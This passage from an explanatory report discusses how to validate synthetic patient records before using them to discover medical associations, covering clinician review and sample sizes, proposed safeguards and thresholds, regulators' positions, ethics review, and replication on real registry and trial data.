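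2. Write down what would disqualify the data before anyone opens a record. The liver clinicians scored six features specified in advance, such as whether the grade of liver function fitted the blood tests and scans. The diabetes team might decide to abandon its search for fast decliners if more than one in ten meets the definition only because of a contradictory entry.

3. Mix in real records, in the same format, and don't tell the reviewers which they are. The reviewers should list faults instead of guessing where a record came from. If they find serious faults in 15% of synthetic records and 12% of real ones, most of their objections are probably to ordinary features of hospital data.

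4. Draw two samples. A random one estimates how common faults are overall, and a targeted one covers the patients who produce the finding. In the earlier example of a rarely used drug, 12 synthetic patients on the drug had kidney failure, 6 of them by mistake. A random sample of 300 from the 100,000 records would have less than a 2% chance of including any of those six. Reading all 12 cases would take an afternoon.

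5. Check rules before narrative. The team should run its automated tests for contradictions first, so that specialists do not spend hours finding pregnant men. The reviewers then check each record against their list, and only afterwards ask whether the whole story makes sense. Whenever they find a new kind of fault, the team should try to write it as a rule and run it on all 100,000 records.

6. Probe known associations and known absences. The reviewers list relationships that must appear, such as a link between protein in the urine and later kidney failure, and pairs that should be unrelated, such as month of birth and kidney failure. The team must use the corrected standard errors for this.

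7. Score each fault by its effect on the conclusion, as in the table below.

8. Settle disagreements only after everyone has scored alone. A reviewer who calls something impossible should give the rule or reference behind the claim, and another specialist can decide if the dispute continues. The team should keep the original scores, because they show how much the reviewers disagreed.

| Severity | Example | What to do |
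|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | An outdated drug name | Ignore it |
| Wrong but irrelevant | An implausible height | Note it |
| Affects the finding | A diagnosis of kidney failure beside normal filtration | Count all such records and repeat the analysis without them |
| Changes the conclusion | The association disappears in the repeated analysis | Drop the finding |

Two recent projects include versions of the sixth step. In *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers*, researchers checked their synthetic data for known risk factors and sex-specific cancers. They wrote rules to reject impossible records, such as those of women with prostate cancer.

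For *Synthetic Hospital*, a physician listed 119 relationships between diagnoses before the researchers built the network of medical facts behind the dataset. The network contained 111 of them (93%), but 15 of those were there because physicians had added links by hand. Without those 15, it would have contained 81%. Most of the eight missing relationships linked conditions with no symptoms in common, such as severe vomiting in pregnancy and a brain disorder it can lead to. The researchers have not yet counted false relationships, which matter just as much to anyone searching for associations.

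### How many records to read

If a share p of all records is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n randomly chosen records is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Records read, all without faults | Fault rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

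If clinicians find no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of records they reviewed. For 20 records, the exact limit is about 14%, so the diabetes team's 100,000 records could include about 14,000 faulty ones. If one of the 20 is faulty, the limit rises to 22%.

These limits hold only if the reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, as the language models in *MeditronFO* did, each limit doubles, and the team would need to review about 600 records without finding a fault to rule out a fault rate of 1%.

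A small sample is much better at revealing a bad dataset than at confirming a good one. In the earlier example, a third of the synthetic fast decliners met the definition by mistake, so a random sample of ten from that group would have a 98% chance of including at least one such record. The team can therefore start by reading ten or twenty records from the group it cares about, and read hundreds only if those pass.

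### The case against relying on experts

Expert review takes a lot of time. If the Coogee clinicians spent their 5 to 30 hours on 40 records, each record took 8 to 45 minutes. At that rate, one clinician would need 38 to 225 hours to review 300 records. Zhou and colleagues argue that manual review is too slow and inconsistent for large datasets.

Targeted sampling reduces the work for clinicians, and so does reviewing the generator's rules instead of its output. For *ESL-Bench*, clinicians reviewed a sample of the templates that set how a health event changes a patient's measurements. They checked the direction, rough size and timing of each change. Correcting one template can fix thousands of records. Reviewing rules works only if the generator has readable ones, so it would not help with the diabetes team's trained generator.

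Experts also disagree with each other. In *Synthetic Hospital*, physicians agreed no more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of −0.05 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Lopes and Félix report −0.04. Their two reviewers agreed on 58% of the notes, but they called most notes synthetic, so they would have agreed on about 60% by chance.

These figures come from asking whether a record seemed real, which leaves each reviewer to choose a standard. Reviewers in one comparison gave Brazilian vocabulary as a reason for calling a note synthetic, although all the real notes came from Brazil. Specific questions should produce more agreement, but none of these studies compared the two approaches. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The physicians in Lai and colleagues' study agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but attributed a quarter of the real records to AI.

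How a team combines its reviewers' votes can matter as much as the votes. Suppose each of five specialists wrongly objects to 10% of sound records, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to fail a record, about 41% of sound records will fail. The team should choose its voting rule in advance and test it on the real records in the sample.

A more serious weakness is that someone reading one record at a time cannot see errors in the population. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how NHS England made notes for 70 synthetic hospital patients. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. Each record was plausible on its own, because many real people have that allergy. The team fixed this by drawing allergies at random according to their national prevalence.

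Clinicians also improved that dataset by pointing out, for example, that the notes did not record whether doctors had ruled out dangerous symptoms, and that some patients had sepsis with no identified cause. But only the "Silver" version has been released so far, and clinicians have not reviewed its finished notes. A label such as "clinically reviewed" could mean that doctors advised on the generator or that they read the final records, so the diabetes team should ask which.

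Reading many records together can expose an extreme error like the penicillin allergies, but not a moderate one. If a condition should affect 1% of patients and the generator gives it to 3%, a sample of 20 will usually contain at most one case. Clinicians should therefore also see summary tables that compare the rates of diagnoses, drugs and test results with the real figures. *ESL-Bench* pairs its template review with this kind of audit against published values. Ortuño and colleagues recommend checking common and rare conditions separately.

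The most important objection for discovery is that experts, like strict rules, may reject findings that are surprising but true. The kidney study suggests that this risk is real, since most of its real patients looked unrealistic to at least one specialist.

The team should not tell the reviewers what it has found, so that they judge the records and not the theory. Reviewers should mark impossible records separately from unfamiliar ones, since only the impossible ones count against the data. The real records in the sample should include some unusual patients, such as those who declined quickly, because a panel that rejects them will probably reject a true discovery too. If the reviewers cannot agree whether a pattern is an error or a surprise, the team should look for it in the source data.

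## What clinicians, health-data bodies and regulators have asked for

Several groups want checks like these to be routine before anyone relies on synthetic data. The most detailed proposal is in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025), an opinion article in *The Lancet Digital Health* about medical AI trained on synthetic tables.

### Synthetic trust

Koul and colleagues define synthetic trust as "unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data". It arises when people assume that a synthetic dataset has kept the clinical validity and demographic variety of a real population. In one of their examples, a generator makes 1,000 patient records from the records of ten Native American people. The 1,000 records look like a large sample but hold no more information about that population than the ten real ones.

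They blame this partly on people's tendency to overrate advanced algorithms, prefer an automated result to their own judgement, and accept data that agree with what they already expect. The last tendency matters most in discovery. For example, a kidney specialist who suspects that a drug does harm will be less inclined to question synthetic records that show it.

The article is about prediction models, but Koul and colleagues also write that real data may be more appropriate for studying drug interactions and patterns of disease progression, because a generator has to preserve complex relationships between variables. The diabetes team wants to study drugs and the decline of kidney function, which are close to both.

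### The safeguards, phase by phase

Koul and colleagues sort their safeguards into three phases: generating the data, developing a model, and deploying it.

| Phase | Safeguard | Value to the diabetes team |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A record of the method, the noise added, the gaps in coverage and the ratio of synthetic to real patients | High |
| Generation | Comparison of real and synthetic distributions | Some, though it can miss lost associations |
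| Generation | Red-teaming by clinicians, and automatic range checks | High |
| Generation | Dynamic time warping, to compare sequences of events | Limited, because it tolerates delays |
| Development | A "performance deterioration index", the change in a model's performance on real data | Only if the team builds a predictor |
| Development | An estimate of how far each prediction depends on synthetic training records | None, because all the team's records are synthetic |
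| Development | A "synthetic fragility index" | Limited |
| Deployment | Tests of whether someone could identify a real patient | High, but the hospital group must run them |
| Deployment | Monitoring of accuracy, and rejection of predictions that rely mostly on synthetic features | None, unless a clinic adopts a model |

The record of how the data were produced is the easiest item to provide and may be the most useful. Koul and colleagues illustrate a gap in coverage with a dataset that has no synthetic patients in stage 5 of chronic kidney disease. That stage is kidney failure, the outcome the diabetes team wants to study, so one line documenting the gap could save the team months. Koul and colleagues also want data holders to disclose the generator's algorithm, parameters and source code. The parameters of a trained network can reveal facts about its source patients, so a hospital group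 might reasonably publish the code and settings but keep the trained network private.

Red-teaming is another name for the stress test with clinicians. Koul and colleagues do not specify how many records the experts should read or what result should stop a release.

The fragility index is meant to detect a loss of variety. It combines a measure of variance from principal component analysis, training methods that protect minorities, and a count of the distinct values each variable takes. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of variables along which patients differ most. Koul and colleagues suggest that synthetic data should keep at least 80% of the diversity in the real data, but they give no formula for the index.

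If the 80% refers to total variance, which is the simplest reading, a generator could lose the fast decliners and still pass easily. Suppose the records contain 80 variables, each scaled to a variance of 1, and losing the fast decliners halves the variance of one of them. The total falls from 80 to 79.5, which is 99.4% of the original. If an analyst keeps only the strongest components, a group that makes up 1% of patients may hardly appear in the calculation.

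For the second item, Koul and colleagues cite SMOTE as an example of protecting minorities. SMOTE creates new patients by interpolating between a real patient from a rare group and that patient's nearest neighbours. This can give a rare group more weight in training a prediction model, but the added patients are themselves synthetic and provide no new facts about the group.

### What supports the numerical limits

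Koul and colleagues propose three criteria for measuring synthetic trust: at most 10% divergence between real and synthetic distributions, at most a 5% loss of sensitivity for under-represented subgroups, and at most a 1% risk of re-identification. They offer these thresholds as examples, without a citation or test to support them. The thresholds are not an established standard, and each is harder to apply than it looks.

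The measure they name for comparing distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a variable with several categories, where R_a and S_a are the shares of real and synthetic patients in category a, it is

D(R‖S) = Σ R_a ln(R_a / S_a)

This divergence has no upper bound, so it is unclear what "10%" means. If it means a threshold of 0.10, the test allows large errors in the rates of rare conditions. A generator that triples the rate of kidney transplants from 1% to 3% has a divergence of only 0.009. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. If the generator leaves out transplants altogether, D(R‖S) is infinite and the generator fails, but with the datasets swapped, D(S‖R) is 0.01 and it passes.

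Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model detects. Limiting how much it may fall in each subgroup is a good idea, because an overall average can hide a failure in a small group. However, few subgroups have enough cases to apply a 5% limit. If a model detects 80 of 100 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends about 8 percentage points either way. Testing the real-data and synthetic-data models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a subgroup with three cases is still too small to apply the limit.

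The 1% limit on re-identification appears to conflict with another proposed safeguard, k-anonymity with k of at least 5. Under k-anonymity, at least k records share each combination of identifying details found in the data. Someone who knows that a neighbour is among five matching records has a 20% chance of picking the right one. A 1% chance would require a k of 100. The two limits are compatible only if the 1% is an average over everyone and the 20% applies to the most exposed people, who in the diabetes data would include patients with rare conditions.

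None of the three criteria tests associations or clusters, so a synthetic dataset could meet all three and still show the opposite of a drug's true effect.

### Where other recommendations agree

In a review for ELIXIR, the European life-science network, Fragkouli and colleagues examined 156 quality measures. They ask whether an analysis of the synthetic data would lead to the same clinical conclusion as an analysis of the real data, which is a better question for discovery. They cite one study that compared confidence intervals from real and synthetic records when predicting the onset of diabetes, and another in which clinicians judged whether the relationships a model had learned were medically plausible. They warn that the large number of measures for health records may be a sign of fragmentation rather than maturity.

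The review found very little specifically on synthetic phenotypes. Of the 22 papers it included on them, 20 were about plants, and only three mentioned a measure of quality. One of those three compared the height and width of real and artificial maize tassels in pixels. The papers on health records include some measures of whether clusters match, but the diabetes team will find no accepted standard for a synthetic group of patients.

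In *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, Declerck, Kalra and colleagues (2026) drew on workshops, presentations and documents from seven EU-funded projects, including SYNTHEMA. They do not present this as a formal study, and many of them work on the projects. They found three recurring difficulties: there was no agreed definition of quality, hospital data systems were not ready, and the legal position was unclear.

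For discovery, the most useful request from Declerck and colleagues is for quality checks at the source and at every later step, because data can be lost before anyone trains a generator. Hospitals extract records, translate local codes into common ones and drop what does not fit. Each step can remove a small group of patients, and comparing the synthetic data with the prepared source data would not reveal the loss. Suppose one of the diabetes team's hospitals records kidney tests under a local code that the translation omits. Its patients would appear never to have had the test, and even a perfect generator would reproduce the mistake. Declerck and colleagues also want evaluators to state which uses a dataset suits, and they expect that exploratory findings may need confirmation in the original data.

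Baschet and colleagues set a stricter standard in their cardiology article. They call for three layers of validation in every publication that uses synthetic heart data: fidelity, utility (training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data) and privacy. The privacy layer consists of simulated attacks that try to find out who was in the source data or to infer their diagnoses. They also want results for each demographic subgroup, a written statement of the purpose for which the data were validated, and limits of acceptability set by cardiology societies and regulators.

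These would be sensible minimum standards for a prediction model. For discovery, the utility test is too weak, because data with the wrong effects for drugs A and B could pass it. The diabetes team should ask for a fourth layer, in which the hospital group compares the estimates the team plans to report.

The white paper from a working group at BDVA, the industry association, is the most positive of these documents and concentrates on infrastructure. Yalic and the other contributors recommend shared benchmarks, sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new methods), public funding and clearer law. Shared benchmarks would make it easier to compare generators, but they would be less informative about a particular hospital's data, because the same damage can change a score by different amounts in different datasets.

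| Source | Main request | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues | Safeguards from generation to deployment | Data holders, developers and clinicians |
| Fragkouli and colleagues | Common measures for each field | Research networks |
| Declerck and colleagues | Better source data, legal clarity and openness | Hospitals, data stewards and legal authorities |
| Baschet and colleagues | Fidelity, utility and privacy tests in every publication | Researchers, medical societies and regulators |
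| BDVA white paper | Benchmarks, sandboxes and funding | Public funders and regulators |

The first four documents all call for evaluation that fits the intended use. Koul, Declerck and Baschet and their colleagues also call for some form of checking against real data. This agreement carries some weight, but the documents are not fully independent. Sofia Tsekeridou co-edited the BDVA paper and co-wrote the article by Declerck and colleagues. The BDVA paper appears in SYNTHEMA's online collection, and Fragkouli and colleagues suggest building their measures into platforms from SYNTHEMA and a sister project, SYNTHIA.

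Koul and colleagues argue that synthetic data should actively correct biases in the source data, not just reproduce them. This conflicts with one of the two roles that Baschet and colleagues distinguish, standing in for real records, because data used this way should give the same results as those records. The disagreement matters a great deal for discovery.

A discovery team needs synthetic data that faithfully reproduce the real data. Suppose the hospital group believes that its doctors underdiagnose kidney failure in women, so it raises the rate among women in the synthetic data. The correction may be fair, and it could improve a prediction model, but any association a discovery team then finds between sex and kidney failure will partly reflect the adjustment. If a data holder corrects anything, it should also release the uncorrected version, or at least list every change.

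Most of this work would fall to the data holder, because only it has the source records. It would have to document the generator, compare estimates, run the privacy attacks and pay clinicians for their time. None of these authors explains who would pay for this at a small hospital. The diabetes team can do the range checks itself and agree to use the data only if the holder does the rest.

### What regulators have published

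Regulators have so far focused mainly on products. Baschet and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no harmonised recommendations define when a synthetic cohort is acceptable for evaluating a medicine or device. They added that, as of 2025, regulators did not broadly trust synthetic data as standalone evidence and required confirmation on real data.

| Text | Binding? | What it means for synthetic data | Does it cover discovery or phenotyping? |
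|---|---|---|---|
| US draft guidance on AI evidence for drugs (January 2025) | No | A general test of whether a model is credible for a stated use | Only when the result supports a regulatory decision |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | No | No separate category for synthetic cohorts | Only as part of a device submission |
| European Medicines Agency reflection paper on AI (2024) | No | Mentions uses but sets no criteria for acceptance | Only indirectly, when results support an application |
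| UK report on synthetic data for AI devices (July 2025) | No | Considerations for regulatory submissions | No, except as part of developing a device |
| European Health Data Space regulation (2025) | Yes | No pass mark for synthetic data | Yes, as a route to real records for research |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | An alternative to sensitive data when developers look for bias | Mostly not, because of an exemption for research |

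#### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The FDA asks companies to state the question, define the model's role in answering it, and assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It then asks them to plan and carry out tests in proportion to that risk.

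FDA guidance consists of recommendations, even in final form, and a company preparing a submission should check for a newer version. The draft excludes drug discovery, meaning the search for new medicines, which is different from knowledge discovery in patient records. Knowledge discovery would fall under the guidance if a company used AI to produce an association and then relied on it to support a safety claim, but the diabetes team's own exploratory search would not.

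The team could still borrow the method. If synthetic records were the only evidence that a drug harms the kidneys, a clinic's decision to stop prescribing it would rely on them completely, and a mistake could hurt patients. Both factors put this use at the highest level of risk.

The FDA's other draft from January 2025 covers devices that contain AI. Baschet and colleagues report that the agency's guidance on such software does not yet treat synthetic patient cohorts as a distinct category of evidence. A manufacturer therefore has to justify them case by case.

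#### The European Medicines Agency and Canada

The European Medicines Agency published a non-binding reflection paper on AI in 2024. A 2025 policy brief from Duke University notes that the paper mentions synthetic data as a way to apply differential privacy and improve model performance. Baschet and colleagues criticise the reflection paper for not setting criteria for using such data as stand-alone evidence.

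The agency considers AI in drug discovery a low risk from a regulatory point of view, since a poor result mainly costs the company money. It expects higher standards once the results form part of the evidence for a medicine.

Canada's Drug Agency goes further in one respect. According to Duke University, its position statement describes AI's potential to generate external control arms (comparison groups from outside a trial) when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. It also mentions predicting how well a treatment works in different subgroups, which is close to phenotyping and is where generators have some of their worst failures. The statement describes a potential use, so it does not show that the agency would accept any particular synthetic subgroup.

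#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has produced the document that deals most specifically with synthetic data. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* describes this joint report, which sets out considerations for using synthetic data in regulatory submissions, especially when they form a substantial part of the evidence. The report complements existing guidance and creates no new legal duty. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* dates the report to July 2025 and calls for more work to move beyond its "preliminary ideas".

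The MHRA also co-sponsors the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a research service that collects anonymised records from general practices. CPRD's synthetic datasets include one on cardiovascular disease from 2020 and one on COVID-19 symptoms and risk factors from 2021. The regulator's involvement does not mean they are certified for discovery, so a team that found an association in the cardiovascular dataset would need the same evidence as for any other synthetic data. The team could apply to CPRD for real records to check the association.

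Other national bodies have also been cautious with synthetic data. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*, a Czech study, lists national platforms exploring such data, including those of NHS England and France's Health Data Hub. It reports that their main uses for the data include testing software and training AI models. Both uses are easier to check than an open-ended search for associations.

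#### The European Union

The European Health Data Space regulation is binding and took effect in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing health data for research apply only from March 2029. National bodies will grant permits for purposes that include scientific research, and approved users will analyse the data in secure computing environments. The regulation sets no accuracy standard for synthetic data used to search for associations. It should help discovery teams mainly by making real records easier to access, so that they can confirm a result or avoid synthetic data altogether.

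The AI Act, which is also binding, requires developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Its requirements for AI in medical devices were due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the date may have changed. Declerck and colleagues expect the Act to bring closer scrutiny of where synthetic training data come from and how developers validated them.

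Under the Act's rules on bias, a developer of a high-risk system may also process sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. This is a reasonable protection for privacy, but generators often misrepresent the subgroups in which bias matters, so a developer should not assume that testing for bias on synthetic data is adequate. Poor agreement with real data in those subgroups would be an argument for using the real records.

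The AI Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, so it probably does not cover the diabetes team's clustering. But the Act and medical device law may both apply if a company turns the cluster into software that predicts which of a clinic's patients will lose kidney function.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises the separate question of whether synthetic records are personal data. SYNTHIA's April 2026 interview with two researchers on the subject, *Navigating the Grey Zone*, reflects this uncertainty in its title. Declerck and colleagues report that institutions often interpret the law conservatively, particularly for rare diseases and small cohorts, where researchers most want a substitute for the real data. Baschet and colleagues argue that no robust, objective method can establish whether a synthetic dataset differs enough from its source to count as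 anonymous.

*Synthetic data in medicine* (2025) proposes a legal and ethical framework for using synthetic data in patient profiling, which is close to phenotyping. Even if synthetic records fall outside the GDPR, a clinic that applies a phenotyping rule derived from them to its own patients is processing real health data, which the GDPR covers.

### Whether research on synthetic data needs ethics review

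By 2025, some universities held that research on synthetic data could skip the usual ethics review. There is a good argument for such waivers. Ethics committees exist mainly to protect people who take part in research, and someone who analyses artificial records doesn't meet patients or read real patients' files. Review also takes time that committees could spend on riskier studies. Susser and colleagues add that it is unclear whether making or using synthetic data counts as human-subjects research under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation that governs it. If it does not, a committee that insisted on review might exceed its authority.

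One objection to synthetic data is that the people whose records are used to make it may never have agreed to this use. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, a review of the European rules, raises this concern about model training, commercial use and sharing across borders. A generator may also copy some patients too closely and so expose them. Even a dataset that exposes nobody can harm a group. Susser and colleagues give the example of a life insurer that raises a person's premiums because it wrongly thinks they resemble people who developed a dangerous condition. A false phenotype could lead an insurer to make that mistake.

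Three recent studies show how differently researchers handle the question:

| Study | Synthetic material | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o summaries of hospital letters | Altered versions of discharge letters | A hospital committee in Ghent approved both making and using them |
| Health coaching messages | 1,300 messages by GPT-2, based on hypothetical situations | The researchers declared the study exempt |
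| Search of clinical documents | Notes by a language model, alongside public records without names | The researchers stated that they needed no approval |

The difference is easier to defend given the data each study used. The hospital's data protection officer also examined the plans for *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* because the project involved secondary use of clinical data. *Multimodal Sentiment and Emotion Analysis Framework for Personalized Health Coaching Messages* used no patient records to write its messages, and its authors accept that later testing in clinics will need formal review. In *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, the real documents were already public. The two exemptions are the researchers' own statements and do not show that their institutions have a general policy.

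A sensible compromise would be for the committee to review the making and release of a dataset once, then let researchers use it for agreed purposes without a new application each time. The committee could ask how the hospital group tested for leaks, which patient groups the data might misrepresent, and what users may do with their results. A study that singled out an ethnic group or led to a change in care would go back to the committee. Researchers would keep most of the speed that makes synthetic data attractive.

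Ethics committees would need help to do this well. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), guidance on ethics review, includes a section on the benefits and risks of synthetic data. It argues that committees examine research too early and warns that they may lack the expertise for AI projects. Early review is a particular problem for discovery because nobody knows at the start which groups of patients the search will pick out. Susser and colleagues suggest involving affected communities when researchers propose a dataset and again in an audit after it is created. They concede that those communities may be hard to identify.

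Neither ethics approval nor an exemption would show whether the diabetes team's findings are true. A committee might approve a dataset that protects everyone's privacy but reverses the effect of a drug. The exemption also covers only the synthetic part of the project. To confirm an association, someone has to analyse real records, which may need approval. The team should apply for that approval before it starts searching, because otherwise it could have a list of suspected drugs and no permission to check them.

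## Repeating a finding on real data and labelling what is released

Once the diabetes team has permission to check its findings on real records, it can search the synthetic data freely, then specify a fixed analysis for each finding it wants to keep. The hospital group runs those analyses on the real records and returns only the results. *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?* (Azizi, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated version called a verification server, which runs an analyst's code on the real data and returns either the real estimates or just how far they are from the synthetic ones.

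Fixing an analysis means writing down which patients to include, how to define each variable, what to adjust for and which test to use. The team should also fix the number of findings it will submit. If it submits 20, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to 0.0025.

### How England's cancer registry does it

Simulacrum is a public synthetic version of part of England's cancer registry, which covers more than 98% of people with cancer in the country. Its makers built it with a Bayesian network, a model of which variables depend on which. Researchers write and test code on Simulacrum, and staff with access to the registry run the code on the real records.

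Elliss-Brookes (2021) describes the best-known example in *How do you do pioneering research without ever seeing the data?* Researchers at King's College London, who never had access to patients' records, wrote their code on an extended version of Simulacrum, and a registry analyst ran it on the real data. Their study in *The Lancet* found that vaccination against human papillomavirus had sharply reduced cervical cancer.

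According to NHS England's *Submitting code to NDRS for a data release* (2023), registry staff run researchers' code free of charge if the work takes them less than three hours and the results are anonymous. Requests wait in a queue, and those that need more staff time go through a formal application. NHS England's *Developing code using Simulacrum for a data release request* adds that researchers must extract data in the registry's database language, do their modelling in R, and supply a draft assessment of whether the results are anonymous. A team without a programmer would need help with this.

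*Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for 18 projects that the drug company Amgen carried out with partners between 2021 and 2024. In the 13 with a known start date, getting from the first code to the final results took an average of 2.3 months, with a range of 22 days to 5.4 months. Running the code took about five hours per project, and each release of results took about two weeks. Twelve projects needed only one run.

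These times exclude study design and project approval. Kafatos and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without synthetic data, and all worked for organisations that run or use the service. The projects typically had predefined research questions, as the vaccine study did, so they provide no evidence about how many associations found by searching Simulacrum would be repeated in the real data.

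In some projects, researchers changed the definition of a treatment after seeing interim results, then had the code run again. That is reasonable in descriptive work, but in a test of a finding it would make the second run another search.

Privacy rules also limit the results a registry returns. In interim results, registry staff hide every count from 1 to 9 and round larger ones to the nearest ten. In final results, they hide counts from 1 to 5. If there were six cases of kidney failure among patients on a drug, the team checking the drug would see that number only in the final results.

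### Defining a successful repeat

The team should decide what counts as success before anyone runs the code, because afterwards almost any result can look like partial confirmation. For the diabetes case, the rules might be:

| Criterion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Direction | The drug goes with more kidney failure in both datasets |
| Intervals | The real and synthetic 95% intervals overlap by at least half |
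| Clinical decision | Both odds ratios are above 1.3, the level at which the clinic would review its prescribing |
| Phenotype members | The rule for fast decliners finds at least 80% of the real ones, and at least 80% of the patients it selects are real ones |

Checking only that an association has the same direction in real data is a weak test. In synthetic hip-fracture patients generated by Claude, the association between independence at admission and at discharge had the right direction, but Momosaki and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.647 for the synthetic patients and 0.285 for the real ones.

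To measure overlap, let A and B be the lengths of the two intervals and C the length of the stretch they share. The overlap is

½ (C/A + C/B)

If the intervals are equally long, an overlap of 50% means the estimates are about two standard errors apart. The synthetic interval must be the corrected one. Even then, wide intervals pass the overlap test easily, so the team also needs a clinical threshold.

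Statistical significance is a poor substitute for that threshold. El Emam and colleagues count two estimates as supporting the same decision if they match in direction and significance. They expect only 80% agreement in studies with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so a sound finding would fail this test one time in five.

They also check whether the synthetic estimate falls within the real 95% interval, and expect this in 83% of cases if there is no bias. That figure is right for two separate groups of patients of equal size. But estimates from an ideal generator's data vary around the source estimate, so if the synthetic dataset is as large as the source, its estimate should fall within the interval 95% of the time. The hospital group should therefore tolerate fewer failures when comparing synthetic data with the source data than when comparing them with data from new patients.

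As an example of the last criterion, suppose clustering the real records identifies 100 fast decliners and the team's rule selects 120 patients, 80 of whom are among those 100. The rule finds 80% of the group, but a third of the patients it selects are not in it, so the rule fails the criterion. Clinicians should also read some of the real charts, because the real cluster may itself be arbitrary.

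### Source data test the generator, new patients test the finding

If an association disappears when the hospital group reruns the analysis on the source data, the generator probably created it. If it remains, the generator copied it correctly, but the association could still be a coincidence among those 10,000 people.

Take the earlier search of 1,000 unrelated pairs of drugs and outcomes in 100,000 synthetic records. With corrected standard errors, about 50 pairs will have a p-value below 0.05. The team then repeats those 50 tests:

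| Where the team repeats the tests | False findings that are significant again, in the same direction |
|---|---|
| The 10,000 source patients | about 36 |
| New patients | about 1 |

The source patients share the coincidences behind the false findings, and new patients do not.

As in the clustering test, the new patients can be people set aside before training or people who arrived later. Simulacrum users could ask for their code to be run on the records of people diagnosed after 2019, the last year version 2.1.0 covers. Testing on patients from the same hospitals can show that a finding was a coincidence, but testing whether it depends on local habits, such as one clinic's prescribing, requires patients from elsewhere.

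The team may struggle to find enough new patients. If 20% take the drug and 4% develop kidney failure within five years, the team needs about 6,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5. It would also have to follow them for five years, so using another hospital's existing records would be much faster.

### The early comparisons

The five MDClone comparisons mentioned earlier were the most varied early test. In *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues (2020) took the five studies from a hospital in Haifa and made five synthetic datasets for each, and 1,000 for three of the studies.

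| Question | Real patients | Synthetic results |
|---|---|---|
| How often do patients on blood thinners also get a drug to protect the stomach? | 12,188 | Almost identical in most groups, but up to 10.5 percentage points off in small surgical groups |
| Does a delay in opening a blocked artery lead to more deaths or heart failure? | 597 | No increase in either dataset; estimates for some other risk factors varied between replicas |
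| Does urea in the blood predict death after heart failure? | 4,590 | Same pattern, with hazard ratios slightly below the real 1.29 and 1.67 |
| Is kidney injury as common after contrast dye for MRI as after dye for CT? | 718 (MRI) and 12,592 (CT) | Generally consistent, but with too few injuries in diabetic MRI patients |
| Which of two insulins causes more low blood sugar in patients with little albumin in their blood? | 4,677 | The same one in all 1,000 replicas |

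The failure in the imaging study matters most to the diabetes team because it concerned kidney injury in people with diabetes. All five replicas contained the same error, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Their estimates still fell within the confidence intervals from the real data, but those intervals were wide because each MRI subgroup had only about 20 injuries.

MDClone's software had two advantages over a general release. It built each dataset for one study, using only the variables the researchers requested. It also came with a report on how many values it had removed to protect privacy. These removals caused much of the instability in small groups.

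*Spot the difference* (2020) reports three more comparisons with MDClone data and describes the results as similar because the differences had p-values above 0.05. This is weak evidence of agreement, since a large difference can still have a high p-value in a small dataset.

Azizi and colleagues made synthetic versions of the clinical trial records of 1,543 people with colon cancer who had received chemotherapy alone, then repeated a published analysis of whether patients with a blocked bowel at diagnosis fared worse.

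| Outcome | Real hazard ratio (95% interval) | Synthetic hazard ratio (95% interval) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.56 (1.11 to 2.20) | 2.03 (1.44 to 2.87) | 61% |
| Recurrence or death | 1.51 (1.18 to 1.95) | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.10) | 86% |

Both datasets support the conclusion that a blocked bowel is a bad sign. But the extra risk of death goes from 56% in one to 103% in the other, which could matter to a doctor deciding how aggressively to treat.

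The researchers noticed that the synthetic intervals were narrower than the real ones, and suggested that the generator had captured the patterns with less noise. The correction described earlier would widen the synthetic intervals. If the synthetic trial was as large as the real one, the corrected interval for death is about 1.25 to 3.31, which still excludes 1, so the main conclusion holds.

### Six epidemiological studies

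In *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?*, Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2026) repeated analyses from six publications with 262 to 113,527 participants. They generated 2,000 synthetic datasets per study using adversarial random forests, a generator built from decision trees, to see how much the results varied. Most results were close to the originals, with average interval overlaps of around 0.8 in several analyses.

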